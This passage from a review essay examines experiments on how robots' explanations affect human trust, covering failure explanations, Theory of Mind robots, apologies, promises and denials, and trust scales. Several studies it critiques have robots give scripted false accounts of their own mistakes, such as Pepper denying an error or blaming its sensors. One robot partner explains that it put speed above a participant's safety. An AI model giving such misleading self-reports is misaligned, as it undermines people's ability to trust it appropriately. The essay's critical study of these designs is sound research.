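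The tasks also differed. The specialists judged routine behaviour, read two possible reasons for it, and rated themselves. The lay people diagnosed failures, read one definite cause, and took a test. Nobody has given the same explanations to both groups, which would directly test whether expertise matters.

Later work at Heriot-Watt kept the 2018 formula of low soundness and high completeness. In 2024, Gavriilidis and colleagues compared expert templates that fit this formula with a language model's texts. The 21 participants, 18 of whom were familiar or very familiar with autonomous vehicles, only chose the text they found clearest and most informative. The comparison therefore did not measure whether brief reasons helped them understand the vehicle.

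### When the explanation adds nothing

More recent evidence is less encouraging about explanations in general. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that chooses its actions based on stored beliefs and goals. The explanations came from the agent's own plans, so they did not rely on an expert's guesswork, as MIRIAM's did.

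The 104 participants read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group got a full explanation, which listed all the relevant goals and beliefs. Another got a contrastive explanation, which gave only the factors that favoured the chosen action over an alternative. The third group got no explanation.

Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Contrastive explanations did produce significantly more trust than full ones. Full explanations did not significantly reduce trust compared with none, so Winikoff slightly overstates the result in writing that they did. However, for two of the six decisions, people who read the full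 explanation were significantly less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

One of those two decisions also involves a low battery. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but heads for a charging station. In an extended version of the paper, Winikoff writes that the full explanation mentions the low battery, the drone's general goal of supporting rescue operations, its not being at the charging station, and the absence of new requests. The contrastive explanation leaves out the battery. It says, in effect, that the drone was moving towards the charger instead of charging because it had not got there yet. When participants later saw the two side by side, they preferred the full version, even though it had made its readers less sure of the drone than no explanation had.

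Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. Another likely cause is that every group, including the one without explanations, had already read that the battery was low. The full explanation repeated this fact, the only one that mattered much, and added three others. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the control group never learned the cause from the robot, so context gave people useful information they lacked.

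The two experiments also measured different things. Winikoff asked people for their opinions of systems that were behaving correctly and did not test whether they could diagnose a fault, so his results do not contradict the evidence that context helps people diagnose faults. They do count against the assumption that a true and thorough explanation is at least harmless.

A designer cannot always know what an operator has already worked out, but she can let the operator ask for more detail. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, an experiment on explanations of AI training data, people who could reveal the detail in stages took in more than people who got summaries, and reported a similar mental load. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently do better than those who got summaries. A chat interface such as MIRIAM suits the staged approach because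 an operator who reads "GPS fix" can ask what it is for if she needs to know.

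## Do a robot's explanations lead people to trust it as much as they should?

An explanation can make people more certain about a robot without making them right more often, as in the 2023 experiment on robot failures. It can also lead them to trust the robot more than they should. Several studies, many by members of the Node's team, found that what a robot says affects how much people trust it, but few checked whether that trust was warranted. The relevant results are mixed, and in some cases people seem to have regained trust for no good reason.

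Suppose a robot guides people through a maze with nine junctions and gives wrong directions at three of them. One person follows it every time, while another follows only the six correct directions. The first complies 100% of the time and the second 67%, yet the second has judged the robot perfectly. If the experimenters counted only compliance, an explanation that turned the first person into the second would look like a failure. Two separate rates avoid this problem:

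correct reliance = correct directions followed ÷ correct directions given

correct rejection = wrong directions refused ÷ wrong directions given

The first person scores 1 and 0, and the second scores 1 and 1. An explanation makes trust more appropriate if it raises one rate without lowering the other.

In *Transparency in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Nesset, Robb and colleagues (2021) studied people's decisions as well as their trust. In their scenario, someone with suspected Covid-19 arrives at a hospital, where a robot performs triage, sorting patients by urgency. The robot's errors affected trust, as earlier research had found, but the effect depended on how transparent the interaction was. If transparency reduces the loss of trust after a serious error, patients may keep relying on a robot that has just assessed them wrongly. The more useful finding is that participants made better-informed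 choices about their health when transparency was high. The University of Edinburgh's record of the paper links it to the ORCA Hub, the earlier programme on offshore robots.

### Robots that seem to know what people think

In 2022 Romeo, McKenna and colleagues, including three of the Node's senior academics, Hastie, Rajendran and Cangelosi, tested whether a robot would benefit from seeming to have Theory of Mind. *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes their online experiment, in which people worked with a robot to get through a maze. They compared a neutral robot, one that explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one that mimicked Theory of Mind.

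To give some invented examples, a neutral robot at a junction might say only "Go left". A technical one might add that its sensor detects more open space on that side. A robot mimicking Theory of Mind might say it knows that its partner can't see round the corner.

Romeo and colleagues report that Theory of Mind affected people's decisions and made their trust "more appropriate with respect to the competencies of the robot". This is a better result than a simple rise in trust. But if a robot only mimics an understanding of its partner, that person may judge its directions accurately and still wrongly believe that it will notice when they are confused. A scripted claim to know what someone is thinking is also hard to reconcile with the draft transparency standard, which requires honest information.

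Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, object that the 2022 experiment simulated the robot's ability. They say it used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person secretly supplies behaviour that participants attribute to the machine. They consider a robot controlled this way closer to a proxy for a human than to an independent agent. The objection matters a great deal for whether a real robot could choose the same words at the right moment, but less for how people respond to a certain way of speaking, since they hear the same words either way.

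Angelopoulos and colleagues, including Cangelosi, therefore built a working model. The European Union, not the Node, funded their work. They adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. In the test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child with Theory of Mind expects Sally to look in the basket, because she still believes the ball is there.

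In the adapted version, a simulated robot tidies away a ball and a teddy bear. The user sees where they are, then fog hides the room and the toys swap places. The robot estimates what the user believes and wants with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(B, D | A, O) = P(A, O | B, D) × P(B, D) ÷ P(A, O)

Here B is the user's belief about where the toys are, D is the toy she wants first, A is the robot's action and O is what she observes. The model starts with a probability for each combination of belief and desire, then raises the probability of combinations that fit what has just happened. For example, the user asks for the ball, but the robot finds the teddy bear where she thought the ball was and tells her about the swap. If she then sends the robot to the other place, the model infers that she now knows where the ball is. If she tells the robot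 to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that she still thinks that toy is the ball, until she can see the teddy bear in the robot's grip.

In the user study, 110 people each interacted online with one of four versions of the robot. The researchers had scripted the robot's lines.

| What the robot took into account | What it did when it reached a toy |
|---|---|
| The user's belief and choice | Reported that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked which one to collect |
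| Her belief only | Reported the swap, then picked up the toy it had found |
| Her choice only | Announced that it was picking up the object she had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the place she had not chosen and announced that it was picking up the object |

Participants rated how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict its next move, and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these ratings into a transparency score. Each of the two robots that took the user's belief into account scored significantly higher than either of the two that did not.

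The pattern was different for trust, which differed significantly only between the robot that allowed for belief alone and the one that ignored both belief and choice. The researchers had predicted that people would trust the most transparent robot most. The evidence is weaker for trust in the robot's performance, where the p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing six pairs of robots. The p-value for moral trust was 0.006, which would remain significant.

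The gain in transparency may also have little to do with Theory of Mind. Only the two robots that took the user's beliefs into account told her about the swap, which was the one thing she needed to know. A much simpler robot could have reported the swap after noticing that the toy did not match her request. The robot that considered only her choice gave her a misleading account, because the object in the place she had chosen was no longer the one she expected. Yet people did not trust it significantly less than either robot that reported the swap.

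The Node's researchers planned to return to the subject. *Theory of Mind and Trust in Human-Robot Navigation* (McKenna, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining a robot navigation task with the Director Task, a psychological test of whether someone can take another person's visual perspective. *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a video demonstration, shows what appears to be the navigation part. The participant sees a maze from above while a small Vector robot sees it from the floor, so she has to take the robot's viewpoint to know which way it means by "left". The demonstration contains no results, and none seem to have followed.

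### Apologies, promises and denials

Trust repair is what a robot says or does after a failure to regain a person's trust. An explanation is one form of it, alongside others that give no reason for the failure. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, tested several kinds of apology online, some with an added warning or promise. The robot failed by giving signals that didn't match its words, as when someone says "left" but points right, and then failed again.

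The mismatches lowered trust overall. Trust was significantly lower when the robot promised to improve and then broke its promise than when it gave a general apology. The lower trust may have been the more accurate response, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that robots should avoid promises. A robot that breaks a promise has failed at the task and also shown that its statements about itself are unreliable, whereas a general apology makes no commitment that a second failure could contradict.

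*Broken Trust* (2024) repeated the experiment with a human actor in place of the robot. Trust fell after the actor's first failure but not significantly after the second. The choice of repair made no significant difference, whereas with the robot it had mattered after the second failure. However, the robot results came from the earlier experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of this contrast.

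For *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, Romeo, Torre and colleagues (2025) moved from online studies to a physical maze. The Node partly funded the work, alongside a joint fund of the University of Manchester, KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Stockholm University. The researchers first asked 50 people online what a robot could do to regain their trust after giving them wrong directions. The most popular of six options were giving a reason, promising to do better and denying the mistake. The main experiment tested these three and left out the other options, including an apology.

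Sixty people then guided Pepper, a humanoid robot, through a maze of blue fabric to find a "treasure" and get back out. They sat in the next room and saw only the view from the front of the robot. At each junction, Pepper listed the options and recommended one, and the participant decided. Participants who got Pepper out before the battery ran down earned a second supermarket voucher. An experimenter secretly steered Pepper, and the researchers had set it to give wrong advice at up to three fixed points. When a participant followed that advice into a dead end, Pepper responded in one of three ways. Half of the participants heard Pepper's default voice, which is high and childlike, and half heard a more natural custom voice. Each combination of response and voice had ten participants.

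The table shows how often people accepted Pepper's recommendations, calculated from the paper's counts of trials.

| What Pepper told people after a mistake | Default voice | Custom voice | Both voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason: its sensors must have been wrong, perhaps because of all the walls | 88.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Denial: its sensors were right and the mistake was not its fault | 80.6% | 89.8% | 84.9% |
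| Promise: it would not happen again | 87.3% | 79.3% | 83.3% |

Romeo and colleagues found no overall effect of the repair strategy on compliance, and conclude that all three strategies worked. The experiment cannot show that any of them restored trust, because it had no group in which Pepper made a mistake and said nothing about it. Among the 44 people who met at least two mistakes, compliance was about the same before and after the second. Pepper's words may have repaired their trust, or the mistakes may never have damaged it, which Romeo and colleagues acknowledge is possible because little was at stake. The lack of a significant difference also does not show that denying a mistake worked as well as giving a reason for it. Denial had the lowest compliance of the three strategies in the default voice and the highest in the custom voice, which is hard to interpret with groups of ten.

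They also report that people followed the custom voice more often, but by their own counts compliance was 85.2% for both voices. The effect they report almost exactly matches the gap between the voices among people who heard the denial, so they seem to have mistaken a difference within that group for a general one.

One result counts against treating regained trust as a sign of transparency. After Pepper's mistake, 53 of the 60 participants said the robot had regained their trust. Only seven said it had not, so at least 13 of the 20 people assigned to the denial said it had. The reason and the denial contradict each other about the sensors, and neither gave the true cause: the researchers had planned the mistakes. People can therefore report restored trust after a false account of the cause, or after no account of it.

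People did decide about a quarter of a second faster after hearing the reason than after hearing the denial. Romeo and colleagues suggest that the reason was more immediately convincing, or that people who heard the denial were still trying to work out what had gone wrong. If the second explanation is right, the people who heard the denial may have been deciding more carefully.

Continuing to follow Pepper may have been reasonable. Participants had no map, and if the robot was right more often than not, following its advice was better than guessing. Still, none of its three responses helped them tell good advice from bad. Thirteen participants suggested that Pepper could have given more information.

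### What does a trust questionnaire measure?

If scores on a trust scale hardly change when a robot fails, researchers cannot use that scale to study trust repair, because they cannot distinguish trust that has recovered from trust that never fell. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (Nesset, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. *Building and breaking trust* (Nesset, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Hastie co-supervised, also compares trust measures before studying repeated failure. Most of the experiments on explanation would have been easier to interpret if they had tested their scales first.

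The Pepper and teddy-bear experiments both used versions of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. The version used with Pepper has 16 items and separates trust in a robot's capacity (its reliability and capability) from moral trust (its ethics and sincerity). This distinction is useful for studying explanations because, if a robot honestly admits that a sensor is weak, people might reasonably trust its capacity less and its sincerity more, and a single total could hide both changes. In the Pepper experiment, neither score differed significantly between repair strategies overall, though ratings were higher when Pepper gave a reason in its default voice.

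Even a sensitive scale measures only what people believe about a robot, and they may not act on those beliefs. *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Delft, found that after a mistake, people's trust beliefs can recover more than their willingness to rely on their teammate. Romeo and colleagues also argue that ratings and behaviour diverged, but their evidence is weaker. They cite people rating the default voice as more trustworthy but following the custom voice more, and neither difference holds across the experiment as a whole.

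### Explaining an error and explaining a choice

The experiments so far mostly treated a robot's failure as a mistake. A robot may also cause harm by doing what its designers intended, for example by taking a fast route when a slower one would have been safer. An honest explanation then reveals the robot's priorities, which people may not like.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, compared errors with deliberate choices. Forty-four students each carried out two simulated military missions, following a partner that could detect explosives. Half had a robot partner and half had a human soldier. In each mission an explosive went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later explained why. In one mission the partner blamed an error, saying, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other it said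 it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The partner acknowledged the danger to the participant in both explanations.

Participants rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether it kept to acceptable principles). The averages below combine human and robot partners, because Kox and colleagues found no differences between the two.

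| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues conclude that the error explanation repaired all three qualities and that the choice explanation repaired only ability. But ability only partly recovered, staying at least a point below its starting level after both explanations. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from participants walking on unharmed. That would not account for the difference in benevolence, which returned to its starting level after the error explanation but fell further after the choice explanation.

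The choice explanation did badly at restoring trust, but it may have helped participants trust their partner appropriately. They learned that it would put speed before their safety, which is a good reason to doubt that it was acting in their interests. They could use that knowledge the next time it recommended a route.

The error explanation is more troubling. A sensor too weak to detect one explosive may well miss the next, so the admission gave participants little reason to think better of the robot's ability, yet their ratings rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The robot may deserve some credit for integrity because it admitted the problem.

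Ratings cannot show whether participants would have followed their partner towards the next explosive. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to measure behaviour after errors and choices. In the study, 75 people searched a virtual-reality maze with an autonomous drone and could take or ignore its advice at each step. So few followed the drone that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.
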